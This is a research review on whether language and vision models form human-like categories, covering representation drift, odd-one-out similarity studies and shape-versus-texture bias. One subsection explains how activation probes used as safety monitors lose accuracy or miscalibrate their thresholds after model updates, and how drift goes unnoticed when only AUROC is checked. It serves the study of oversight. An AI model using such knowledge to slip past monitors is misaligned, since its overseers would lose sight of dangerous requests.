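To find out whether a model's category of birds is stable, researchers should test the model on the same items at every checkpoint. The items should include penguins and bats as well as robins, because a change in membership or typicality could easily go unnoticed if only clear cases were tested.

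The checkpoints should be close together. Comparisons should also cover equal stretches of training, because sets of carriers always look more alike over short gaps. In Wilam's first analysis, twelve constructs seemed to settle at the same moment near the end of training, where checkpoints could be compared only with close neighbours. The apparent settling disappeared when Wilam corrected for this.

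Researchers also need to align the vectors from different checkpoints, because a whole layer could rotate, and the next layer adjust to match, without any change specific to birds. They could use items that are not animals, such as tools and foods, to find the rotation that best maps the old vectors onto the new ones. If the old bird direction still differs from the new one after that rotation is applied to it, birds have moved relative to other things. Researchers could also compare the similarities between items, since a rotation leaves those unchanged.

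Two estimates of the same direction can differ by chance. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a study of how directions change from layer to layer within a model, measured this difference by splitting each concept's examples in half and estimating the direction from each half. The two estimates had a cosine of 0.970, or an angle of about 14 degrees, although the direction itself had not rotated. Nabi's cosine of 0.453 is far lower, but the difference due to chance can vary between models, so it should be measured on the same data as the result.

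Finally, the researchers should remove the direction or the neurons at several checkpoints and measure the effect on what the model concludes about birds. The studies above each met some of these requirements:

| Study | Same items | Checkpoints | Alignment | Chance variation | Test of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilam | Yes | 35, some of them 1,000 steps apart | Followed individual neurons | Generated all prompts twice | Removed carriers of 16 constructs |
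| Du and colleagues | Yes | 13, 50 steps apart | One shared dictionary | Repeated with other training methods | Added and removed latents |
| Tang and colleagues | Yes | 4 to 6 | None | Tested each capsule on unused members | None |
| Nabi | Yes | 2 models | None | Estimated each direction in two ways | None |
| Si and Qin | Yes | One after each task | Compared similarities as well as vectors | Trained several networks | None, but they did restrict drift |

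None of these studies measured whether typical members stayed typical or whether borderline items moved in or out of a category. The evidence about drift is therefore much more about directions and neurons than about the categories themselves.

### Monitors trained on earlier checkpoints

Drift matters in practice because developers can use probes as monitors, for example to check a model's vectors for signs that a request is dangerous or that private information is involved. If the developers update the model but keep the old monitor, it may miss cases it used to catch.

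*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning models while leaving their monitors unchanged. The monitors became less accurate, but probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy. The information was usually still in the model, but along a different direction. The damage depended on the subject of the training. Fine-tuning on privacy did the most harm to monitors for private information, while safety training had comparatively little effect on monitors for refusals.

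Rotation doesn't always stop a probe from working. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites a paper by Tsatsos titled *Linear probes transfer from base to distilled language models despite rotation*. Both results can hold if some categories are much better separated than others, because a probe can still tell two distant groups apart after a 60-degree rotation.

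A monitor can also fail when the direction stays the same but the scores shift. Suppose dangerous requests score 2 on average and harmless ones score −2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor raises an alarm above 0. It then flags 2.3 percent of harmless requests. If an update adds 1.5 to every score, it flags 31 percent of them. AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores doesn't change, so developers who check only AUROC would miss the problem.

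Probes that monitor a model can last longer if they describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples, which developers run through the updated model. If the whole layout rotates, the references rotate with it and the similarities stay the same. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested such probes after fine-tuning that affected when models refuse requests. Ordinary probes clearly deteriorated, but on Qwen2.5-7B the best-performing version of the new probes lost 0.1 to 1.2 points on average. The method should work less well if dangerous requests move relative to the references.

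After updating a model, developers should test its monitor on labelled examples and check the alarm threshold before relying on it. A fall in the number of alarms could mean that the model is receiving fewer dangerous requests, or that the monitor no longer detects them. Retraining the monitor solves only part of the problem, because a new probe can match the old labels perfectly even if the updated model now treats different requests as dangerous, or no longer uses that information to produce its answers.

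## Whether models judge objects alike or different as people do

Researchers can compare a model's categories with people's by showing both the same objects and comparing which ones each treats as alike. To check whether training has changed a model's category of birds, they can compare the model's vectors before and after, but they can't compare a model with a person this way because nobody can read a person's vectors.

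### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a bus, and picks the one least like the other two. Picking the bus implies that the cat and the dog are the most similar pair. People don't rate similarity with numbers, so differences in how they use rating scales don't matter.

The third object affects which properties people compare. *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tomato, which someone might pair with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food. With a lipstick and a rock, the same person might pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown.

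The largest collection of such judgments uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 nameable objects. These objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so researchers collect judgments on a random sample. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the collection grew to 4.7 million usable judgments from 12,340 online workers. (This Du is not the one who followed a model through reinforcement learning.) The researchers who ran the task had discarded another 15 percent of the answers, including those from people who responded too fast to have looked properly.

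People often disagree about a triplet, which limits how well any model can predict their answers. If 15 out of 25 people pick the bus, a model can match at most 60 percent of the answers, by always picking the bus. Zheng and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and averaged the share of people who gave the most popular answer. This gave a noise ceiling of about 67 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. A model that scores 60 percent therefore achieves almost four-fifths of the possible improvement over guessing.

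### From choices to dimensions

To work backwards from choices to similarities, researchers assume that people are more likely to pick a pair the more similar it is:

P(cat and dog) = exp(S(cat, dog)) / (exp(S(cat, dog)) + exp(S(cat, bus)) + exp(S(dog, bus)))

P(cat and dog) is the probability that a person pairs the cat with the dog, leaving the bus as the odd one out, and S is the similarity of two objects. If S is 2 for the cat and the dog and 0 for the other two pairs, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 1), or about 0.79. If S for the cat and the dog were 4 instead, the probability would be about 0.96.

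Zheng and colleagues gave each object a vector of 90 entries and defined S as the dot product of two vectors. Their program started with random vectors and adjusted them to make the observed choices as probable as possible. No entry could be negative, and a penalty grew with the sum of all the entries, much like the sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder. The penalty shrank many entries almost to zero, which left 49 dimensions. A typical object had values above zero on 14 of them.

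Suppose there are only two dimensions, food and red, and that tomato is (1.5, 1), milk is (1.5, 0), lipstick is (0, 1) and table is (0, 0). Given tomato, milk and lipstick, the rule pairs tomato with milk with probability 0.72. Given tomato, lipstick and table, it pairs tomato with lipstick with probability 0.58. The vectors are the same both times, so a person's choices can vary with context even if their concepts don't.

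The two limits also make it possible to name the dimensions. Suppose a cat is at (1, 0) and a bus at (0, 1), where the first entry stands for animal and the second for vehicle. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The dot products stay the same, so the rotated vectors predict the same choices, but neither entry has a clear meaning. The rule against negative entries excludes the rotated vectors. The penalty would also disfavor them, because the absolute values of their entries add up to 2.83 instead of 2.

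People name each dimension by looking at the photographs with the highest values on it. The full set of 4.7 million judgments produced 66 dimensions. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists most of their names, including "animal-related", "food-related", "valuable or precious", "red" and "long or thin".

The 49 dimensions of Zheng and colleagues predicted 63.7 percent of new choices, close to the ceiling, while vectors computed from text predicted at most 49.3 percent. But the best text vectors matched the 49 dimensions at assigning objects to 23 categories (both 84.6 percent) and predicted typicality ratings about equally well. A system can therefore sort objects into the same categories as people do and still differ from them on how similar many of those objects are.

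### Image networks

Researchers infer an image network's choice from its vectors for the three photographs. They find the two vectors with the smallest angle between them and count the remaining photograph as the odd one out. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) did this for a wide range of networks and compared the results with 1.46 million human judgments from an earlier stage of the THINGS collection.

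Networks that labelled photographs more accurately were hardly any better at matching people's choices (the correlation was 0.099). Neural collapse, in which a network's classes end up equally far apart, may explain this. Such a network can label every photograph correctly, but its vectors give no basis for choosing the odd one out.

The number of weights in a network also made no difference to how well it agreed with people. To find out what did, the researchers compared networks that differed in only one respect. Agreement varied with the training objective but was about the same across network designs. For example, one kind of objective rewards a network for giving similar vectors to two altered copies of a photograph and different vectors to different photographs. Networks trained this way matched people better than networks trained only to give the copies similar vectors, even though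 the second group was better at labelling.

Training data also mattered. Networks trained on captioned pictures, or on a very large and varied set of labelled photographs, generally matched people's similarity judgments more closely than networks trained on ImageNet alone.

Many of the networks contained useful information but weighted it wrongly. The researchers fitted a table of weights that stretched some directions in a network's space and shrank others. This substantially increased agreement with people on objects that had not been used in the fitting. Agreement also rose on two other collections, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones were close together.

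Even with this help, the best networks reached only 60 to 61.5 percent. The picture-and-caption networks among them scored about the same as one another, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so the researchers doubted that more images would close the gap. The networks represented food and animals well, but sports equipment and objects associated with royalty less well.

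### Dimensions in language models' choices

Du and colleagues put the 4.7 million triplets to two models that can answer in words. GPT-3.5 received a written description of each object, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a Google model, received the photographs. The researchers then fitted 66 dimensions to each model's choices, the same number as for people:

| | People | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
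| Own choices that the dimensions predicted | 64.1% | 56.7% | 63.4% |
| Noise ceiling for own choices | 67.2% | 65.1% | 73.8% |
| Objects assigned to the right one of 18 categories | 87.1% | 83.4% | 78.3% |
| Dimensions that matched a human one | | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 |

The first two rows show how predictable each system's own choices were, not how often the models agreed with people. The models' ceilings are below 100 percent because the models, like people, did not always give the same answer to the same triplet. The dimensions covered 91 percent of the distance from chance (33 percent) to the ceiling for people, but only 74 percent for each model. The models' 66 dimensions therefore leave out more of what made their choices predictable than the dimensions for people do.

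Dimensions for animals, food, electronics and vehicles appeared in all three systems. The models lacked the dimensions people had for white, red, black and tubular things. Gemini had no separate dimension for red or black even though it saw the photographs. The models also had some narrower dimensions, such as vegetables, livestock and headwear, which people seem to cover with broader ones.

The last row of the table uses a generous standard. Du and colleagues counted a dimension as matching if its correlation with a human dimension was above 0.4, but two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16 percent of their variation. The models also relied on fewer dimensions than people did. The researchers needed 7 to 13 dimensions per object to predict people's choices almost as well as all 66 dimensions did, compared with 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5 and 2 to 10 for Gemini.

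Both models are now several generations old, but Xu and colleagues found similar results with Llama 3 70B. The vectors they obtained from it with a reverse dictionary also fell short of the ceiling on THINGS and diverged from people's judgments on visual dimensions.

### The same choice for different reasons

Two systems can agree on the odd one out for different reasons. Suppose the similarity of 2 between the cat and the dog has two parts. For a person, 1.5 comes from an "animal" dimension and 0.5 from a "furry" one, while for a network, 0.5 comes from "animal" and 1.5 from "furry". Both pick the bus as the odd one out with probability 0.79. If we remove the "animal" dimension, the person's probability falls to 0.45 and the network's to only 0.69. If we remove "furry" instead, these two figures swap.

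In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) applied this method to people and to VGG-16, an image network trained on ImageNet's labels. They simulated 20 million choices by the network among 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects, then fitted 70 dimensions to the network's choices and 68 to people's. The resulting similarities for the network and for people correlated at 0.55.

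Without knowing which dimensions came from people, two raters classed each one as mainly visual (such as "round" or "green"), mainly about meaning (such as "food-related"), or a mixture. They agreed 82 percent of the time, and a third rater settled the rest. Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, even though the people had seen only photographs, with no names. Visual and mixed dimensions were much more common in VGG-16 and four other networks. The visual bias was smaller in CLIP, which learned from captions.

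The researchers then removed one dimension at a time for 10 million triplets and recorded which removal affected the choice most. The most influential dimension usually concerned meaning for people, while for VGG-16 it was usually visual or mixed. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice but relied on very different dimensions.

Dimensions with the same name could still differ between people and the network. Some animals scored high on the human "animal" dimension but very low on the network's, which was also high for cages and mesh. Mahner and colleagues had first checked the network's dimensions by marking the parts of a photograph that mattered most, generating new images that scored highly, and changing colours, shapes and backgrounds. These checks seemed to confirm the names, and the differences became clear only when the researchers compared the network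 with people directly. A name that fits a dimension's top examples is therefore weak evidence of what the dimension represents, as it is for the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

### What makes a language model's judgments human-like

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 language models with 100 million to 42 billion weights. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third, using 128 THINGS objects. They used each model's answers to make a 30-dimensional map of the objects. They then scored the model by how much of the variation in the human map its own map accounted for, the same measure Suresh and Mukherjee's team had used to compare tasks.

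Larger models tended to score higher, but they also tend to have wider layers, more training text and more training on following instructions. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect of each ingredient with the others held equal:

| Ingredient | On its own | With the others held equal |
|---|---|---|
| Training to follow instructions | Higher scores | 0.13 |
| Units in each layer's main calculation | Correlation of 0.40 | 0.049 |
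| Length of the model's vectors | Correlation of 0.54 | 0.048 |
| Amount of text the model can take in | Correlation of 0.35 | 0.042 |
| Number of weights | Correlation of 0.45 | No significant effect |
| Training on pictures as well as text | No effect | −0.102 |

Training to follow instructions was the strongest predictor, and it remained a strong one when the researchers repeated the study with 213 words for emotions. The negative figure for pictures is less reliable, because few of the models had learned from pictures. Developers had built these models for other purposes, so the comparison can't show that any ingredient caused the difference.

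A simpler explanation for the effect of instructions is that training on them may mainly help a model use the similarity structure in word statistics when it answers questions. The researchers inferred each model's similarities only from its answers, so a model that is bad at answering questions will produce a noisy map even if its vectors are arranged much like people's. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector and answers no questions, scored notably high when the researchers used its vectors directly, so word statistics already contain much of this structure.

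A model's general ability only partly predicts these scores. The scores correlated at 0.74 with results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied, difficult tasks, but at only 0.36 with those on MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored lower than some of the open models, although it is much stronger than they are. In the few model families with saved checkpoints, training on example answers and on people's preferences raised the scores, while reinforcement learning with checkable answers had little effect.

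Studdiford and colleagues also found that the models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food. The models also matched people better on typical members of a category than on atypical ones, and worse on words with several meanings.

### Teaching a network human similarities

Researchers can also use human judgments to train a network. *To See Like a Human* (Beck, 2021) describes work by Ruairidh Battleday, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths at Princeton. In 2019 their group trained classifiers on the share of people who chose each label for a photograph, such as 70 percent for "deer", instead of on one correct label. The classifiers' answers became more like people's. The classifiers also became more resistant to tiny changes to a picture that fool ordinary classifiers.

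In 2020, Battleday and colleagues published the large comparison of prototype and exemplar models described earlier. According to Beck, the choice between the two kinds of model mattered less than whether the vectors placed dogs near cats and planes near trucks, as people do.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) present AligNet, an attempt to give networks this arrangement, in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that the THINGS judgments cover only a few thousand images, so a powerful network trained directly on them would overfit and forget many of its other skills. The AligNet team therefore worked in three steps.

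First, they made a "teacher" from SigLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions. They kept the network's weights fixed and fitted a matrix and a constant that transform its final vectors, so that the teacher's choices would match people's. A penalty kept the matrix close to one that scales every direction equally, which preserved most of the information in SigLIP's vectors about small differences. The teacher reached 61.7 percent on THINGS, where the ceiling was 66.7 percent.

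Next, they used the teacher to generate millions of new judgments on about a million images. They sorted the ImageNet photographs into clusters by the teacher's vectors, then repeatedly drew two photographs from one cluster and a third from another. For each triplet, the teacher gave the probability that each pair was the most similar.

Finally, they trained other networks, the "students", to give the same probabilities as the teacher, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights. For each triplet, the error was:

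loss = the sum of p · ln(p / q) over the three pairs

Here p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's. If the teacher gives the pair of cat and dog a probability of 0.79 and splits the rest equally among the other pairs, a student that gives every pair the same probability has a loss of 0.43, and one that matches the teacher has a loss of 0. Training on probabilities lets the student learn which choices are uncertain, whereas if the target were just "bus", it could always reduce its loss by becoming more certain of that answer.

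To test the students, the researchers collected new judgments from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. Some contained very different things, some contained members of one category, and others tested the boundary between categories. A network was correct if it chose the most popular human answer:

| Triplets | Before training | After training | One person against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different things | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
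| Members of one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary between categories | 70.4% in one captioning network, up to 93.7% in a classifier | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The gains were largest for very different things. One classifier had scored little better than chance on these, although classifiers did well at the boundary between categories. Before training, it placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, and afterwards it placed them near other animals. Two 2025 versions of Gemini roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better original networks, but did clearly worse than the student networks.

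The students score above the human figure because they predict the group's answer better than one person does, which doesn't mean that they judge similarity better than people. If 79 percent of people pick the bus, a network that always picks the most popular answer scores 100 percent, while a randomly chosen person agrees with that answer 79 percent of the time.

The student networks also became more likely to be uncertain about the triplets that people took longer to answer. For triplets of very different things, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response time rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

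Because the students were trained on odd-one-out judgments, their gains on other tasks are more informative than their gains on those judgments. The researchers tested four networks on ten collections of images, with one labelled example of each class, and the training improved 32 of the 40 results. The students also did better when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images. On a set of photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

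These gains support the view that the original networks lacked a useful arrangement of broad categories. The human judgments may not explain all of the gains, since every generated triplet contrasted two clusters, which by itself encourages a network to separate broad groups. But in a follow-up study, when a student disagreed with a comparison network that lacked the human alignment, every participant sided more often with the student. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that their method ignores how context changes similarity. They add that a perfect match with people may not be desirable, because people's judgments contain errors and vary between cultures.

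### Whether matching choices mean matching concepts

A network that reached the ceiling on THINGS would predict people's choices as well as any model could, but it might not have their concepts. Researchers could test whether it groups a cat with a dog because both are animals or because both are furry by using a triplet in which the two reasons conflict, such as a cat, a goldfish and a fur hat. Most random triplets don't test this, because things that differ in kind usually differ in appearance too. A network could therefore get a high overall score despite the differences that Mahner and colleagues found.

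The similarities derived from a model's answers can also differ from those derived from its vectors. Du and colleagues compared the two for 48 objects and found a correlation of 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. The similarities from Qwen2-VL's answers correlated with people's at 0.70, while those from its vectors did so at 0.42. The researchers took Qwen2-VL's vectors from the part of the model that processes pictures, before its language part had used them, so some of the gap may be between two stages of the same calculation. Even so, two studies could reach different conclusions about how human-like a model is just because one used its answers and the other its vectors.

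Concepts also have uses beyond judging similarity. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people on about 4,400 words. The models recovered features of meaning that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not those that do. A model could therefore pair a rattle with a drum, as most people would, and still represent poorly how either feels in the hand.

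Another objection is that the likeness comes from people, who wrote the text, took and labelled the photographs, chose the objects and designed the tests. Human-like results may therefore be unsurprising. This is a strong objection to the claim in the title of Du and colleagues' paper that human-like representations "emerge naturally", because their results can't show that a learner without human data would form the same categories. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that the models have human-like categories. Children also learn many of their categories from people's words and from objects that people made, and we still count those categories as the children's own.

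Training on human data doesn't guarantee human-like similarities either. People took and labelled ImageNet's photographs, yet a classifier trained on them performed near chance on triplets of very different things. The method of fitting dimensions doesn't produce human-like results from every input either. Du and colleagues found no clear meaning in the dimensions it produced from random vectors, and very few semantic dimensions when they applied it to SimCLR, a network that learned from photographs without labels. The SimCLR result shows that the method can't be the only source of the likeness between models and people, but it also fits the view that much of the likeness comes from human words.

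The tests limit what researchers can find. THINGS contains only objects with common English names, and Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the 66 found for people. The descriptions they gave GPT-3.5 came from WordNet, Google and Wikipedia, and such definitions often state an object's category. If a model grouped things in a way that no human language has a word for, these tests would probably show it only as a low score or a hard-to-name dimension.

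To test whether human-like categories can form without human data, researchers would need a learner whose experience people had neither selected nor labelled. A robot exploring by itself comes closest, but even Araki's robot handled household goods made by people, and it learned partly from people's words.

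## Which cues decide the category: outline, texture and culture

An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so a correct label doesn't show which one a system used. To find out, researchers make pictures in which the cues conflict or one is missing.

### Cats with elephant skin

The best-known conflict test comes from Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks.) The researchers used a program that gives one picture the surface texture of another, and produced, for instance, a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly called it a cat, while the image networks of the time mostly called it an elephant. Leaving out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, the results were:

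| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

VGG-16 is also the network whose similarity judgments depended more on visual dimensions than people's did.

The researchers had first removed texture altogether. Networks recognised black silhouettes much less often than people did, and did even worse on drawings of edges. But these networks had learned only from photographs, so any image unlike a photograph might have confused them. The conflict pictures look more like photographs, so they are a fairer test.

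Geirhos and colleagues made networks choose shape more often by training them on pictures with altered textures. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) cites a study in which other changes to the training pictures also reduced the bias toward texture. It also cites a study of 52 models in which those trained on the most data made the most human-like mistakes.

### Preferring a cue and being able to use it

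The percentages in the table count only shape and texture answers and leave out all others. Suppose one network classifies 100 conflict pictures, and 10 of its answers match the shape, 2 match the texture and 88 match neither. Its shape score is 10 out of 12, or 83 percent. A second network with 60 shape answers and 30 texture answers scores only 67 percent, although it identified the shape six times as often.

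To avoid this problem, *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) used pairs of pictures made from the same small patches. One arrangement of the patches might look like a rabbit and the other like a teapot. To recognise both, a network has to use the arrangement as well as the patches. Among 86 models, DINOv2, SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP did best. SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP learned from captioned pictures, but DINOv2 learned from pictures without text, so a network can become relatively good at recognising overall shape without language.

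A conflict test can also exaggerate how much a network depends on the winning cue. Suppose texture gives a network evidence of strength 3, and shape gives it evidence of strength 2.5. Texture wins every conflict, but without texture, the network may still label the image correctly from its shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) found something like this in ResNet-50. The network kept 80 percent of its performance when the researchers suppressed texture, and 83 percent when they suppressed overall shape.

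ResNet-50 could do without much of either cue if it relied on short pieces of outline, such as the curve of an ear. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) had found evidence that networks use such pieces. When they scrambled the shapes of objects, people's accuracy fell to 28 percent, but the networks kept giving the same labels. When they changed the edges locally but kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty and the networks failed. Baker and Elder (2022) followed this up in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, using animal silhouettes whose parts they had rearranged.

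More recent networks can favour shape and still be bad at recognising it. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026), five of the best networks identified the shape in 35 percent of conflict pictures and the texture in 27 percent, so they favoured shape, unlike the networks of 2018. People identified 87 percent of the shapes when asked for the shape, and 56 percent of the textures when asked for the texture. The networks received no such instruction, so the tests were different, but even if we accept either answer from the networks, they were right only about 61 percent of the time.

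### Outlines filled with crosses

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a comparison of people with more than 200 networks in the journal *iScience*. The news agency dpa-AFX describes it in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* ("AI has serious weaknesses in recognising shapes"). The networks varied widely in design and training. The researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories in several ways:

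- Black silhouettes kept the outline and removed everything inside it.
- Patches of texture, such as fur, had no recognisable outline.
- Many small objects, packed together to fill the picture, kept the details but destroyed the usual outline.

None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. When only the silhouette could identify the object, the networks consistently did worse than people.

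In another experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could name them easily, but most of the networks failed completely, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles, chain mail or threadworms. Some of these answers are reasonable descriptions of the crosses, and the networks had to choose one label from a fixed list, so they couldn't answer "a cat made of crosses". The experiment is therefore better evidence about which cue determines the label than about whether the networks detected the outline. The silhouettes, which contain no competing pattern, are stronger evidence that networks are worse than people at using outlines.

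Overall, networks trained on both pictures and text had success rates much closer to people's, but they lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted an object's shape or showed the shape alone. This is compatible with SigLIP2's success on visual anagrams, because a network can use shape better than other networks and still use it worse than people, and because the anagrams keep some natural texture that a silhouette lacks.

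Neither dpa-AFX nor Deutschlandfunk (2026), a German broadcaster that also covered the study, reported the scores or said whether the 200 networks included general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini, which answer questions about pictures, so we can't assume the result applies to them. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) tested models of this kind, and its many tasks included silhouettes filled with repeated characters or short lines. But developers have since replaced the models of early 2025 several times.

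### Rules that monkeys can learn

A picture shows outline and texture, but some categories depend on facts it doesn't show. Monkeys are useful for identifying these categories, because they see much as people do but have no language or human customs.

Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, discusses a study that tested three rhesus monkeys on new pictures because several rules can fit the familiar ones. For example, a learner that has seen a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other might put a penguin with the flamingo because both are birds, or with the tuna because both swim.

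The monkeys saw one picture at a time on a touchscreen and dragged it into one of two boxes. They got juice for correct choices and had to work out the rule from these rewards. With about 100 training pictures, they learned to separate animate from inanimate things in a few days, reaching about 90 percent correct. They did worst on unusual examples, such as a coiled snake or a roast chicken (which the researchers counted as inanimate). The monkeys also learned to separate natural from artificial things, and mammals from reptiles and amphibians.

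When the researchers tested three of the rules on thousands of new photographs from THINGS, the monkeys did about as well on kinds of object that had never appeared in training as on familiar kinds, so they were not just remembering similar pictures. A single obvious cue can't explain their success either. When sorting animate from inanimate things, the monkeys still did well on silhouettes and on cartoons without natural textures. They also recognised 70 to 80 percent of mammals and non-mammals after the researchers had distorted the fur.

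The researchers then tried rules that depend on human knowledge. One separated things to do with fire, such as lighters and fire extinguishers, from things to do with water, such as taps and bathtubs. Another separated objects from Western culture, such as Easter eggs, from objects from Eastern culture, such as mooncakes. Guessing would give 50 percent on every rule:

| Rule, tested on new pictures | Monkeys | Networks trained on images alone | People |
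|---|---|---|---|
| The three rules tested with THINGS | 75–93% | Above 90% | Nearly perfect |
| Fire or water | 46–64% | 53–75% | Nearly perfect |
| Western or Eastern | At chance | 46–60% | Nearly perfect |

CLIP, which learned from captions, did better than the image-only networks on the last two rules and was above chance on both. Across all the rules, networks trained without language were most like the monkeys in which pictures were easy or hard for them, and networks trained with language were most like people.

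### What can be learned from appearance

These results suggest a practical way to tell perceptual categories from cultural ones. A category is perceptual for a given learner if that learner can recognise unfamiliar members by how they look. Animals tend to share visible features that artefacts lack, and these are enough for a monkey or an image network to sort most of them correctly. A lighter and a fire extinguisher, by contrast, share little except what people do with them.

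In one control experiment, the researchers assigned 32 kinds of object to the two boxes at random. The monkeys slowly learned which box each training picture belonged in, but did poorly on new pictures of the same objects. To a monkey, "Western or Eastern" may seem just as random. A mooncake belongs with a Chinese knot because of history and custom, and someone who doesn't know that background can't tell from the objects' appearance that they go together.

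Other evidence suggests that the category of living things can come from vision. Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, used a different kind of visual anagram, a picture that can look like an animal one way up and an object the other way. Turning the picture leaves its colours and texture the same, so colour and texture can't explain a difference in how people respond to it. Boger and Firestone conclude that people's vision processes animacy itself, as well as the simpler features that usually accompany it.

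However, success at sorting animals doesn't show that a monkey has the human concept of an animal. The monkeys had trouble with roast chicken, which still looks somewhat like a bird. To count it as inanimate, the monkeys had to know, or learn from the rewards, that being dead matters more than having a bird's shape. People similarly have to put what they know about animals ahead of appearance to judge that Keil's disguised raccoon is still a raccoon.

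It is also unclear how much of CLIP's advantage comes from language. CLIP was trained on far more pictures, and more varied ones, than networks trained on ImageNet, so its training pictures may have included more mooncakes. The captions could also have helped by connecting mooncakes with festivals and other Chinese food. To separate these explanations, researchers could train two networks on the same pictures, one with the captions and one without. The people in the study, who worked or studied in China, could have learned about mooncakes from conversation, from eating them, or both. The experiment therefore shows that some categories require knowledge beyond what an object looks like, but it doesn't show that this knowledge has to come through language.

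### A different kind of category or a different history of seeing

Some researchers think that networks' use of texture shows that their categories differ in kind from human ones. If a person's category of cats depends on how a cat's parts fit together, and a network's depends on fur and short pieces of outline, the two categories have different intensions even if the person and the network sort every ordinary photograph the same way. Training networks to sort photographs may never remove this difference. *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify Objects* found that networks trained to classify many objects did not become as sensitive as people to the relations between an object's parts.

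Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, attributes the bias to the design of convolutional networks, whose small filters favour local patterns. Kayyam argues that more data will not fix this in networks that only pass information forward, and that these networks need new designs that can combine distant parts of a picture. Training a network to prefer shape also has limits. In *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks*, people scored 0.89 on a test of three-dimensional shape, ordinary ImageNet networks scored 0.70, and networks trained on Geirhos and colleagues’ images with altered textures scored 0.68.

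The opposing view is that people and networks differ because they have seen different things. An ImageNet classifier learns from separate still photographs, while a child walks around objects and sees them from many sides and in changing light. Children's use of cues also changes with experience. Between about 18 and 24 months, toddlers start to rely much more on shape when extending a name to new objects.

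Networks whose training more closely resembles human experience have done better. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) trained networks on sequences of views and information about the viewer's movement. These networks matched people's accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes work by Fenil Doshi, Talia Konkle and George Alvarez in which even simple networks that only pass information forward learned to join fragments into an outline. This weakens the claim that such networks can't combine distant parts of a picture, although joining fragments is a smaller task than recognising a cat.

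Research on marmosets, which are small monkeys, gives another reason to doubt that recognition by shape is specially human. *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape* reports that people and marmosets could both tell two faces apart by shape despite changes in size, angle and lighting. ResNet-50 scored 59 percent, where guessing gives 50, but it had scored 92.5 percent on a similar task with objects. Marmosets have no language, so this ability can't require words or human culture. But marmosets differ from ResNet-50 both in their brains and in what they have seen, and the comparison can't show which difference matters.

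The success of DINOv2 and SigLIP2 on visual anagrams leaves the same uncertainty, because it fits both Kayyam's argument about design and the argument about experience. Both models are transformers, which can combine information from distant parts of a picture at every layer, and both learned from much larger collections than ImageNet.

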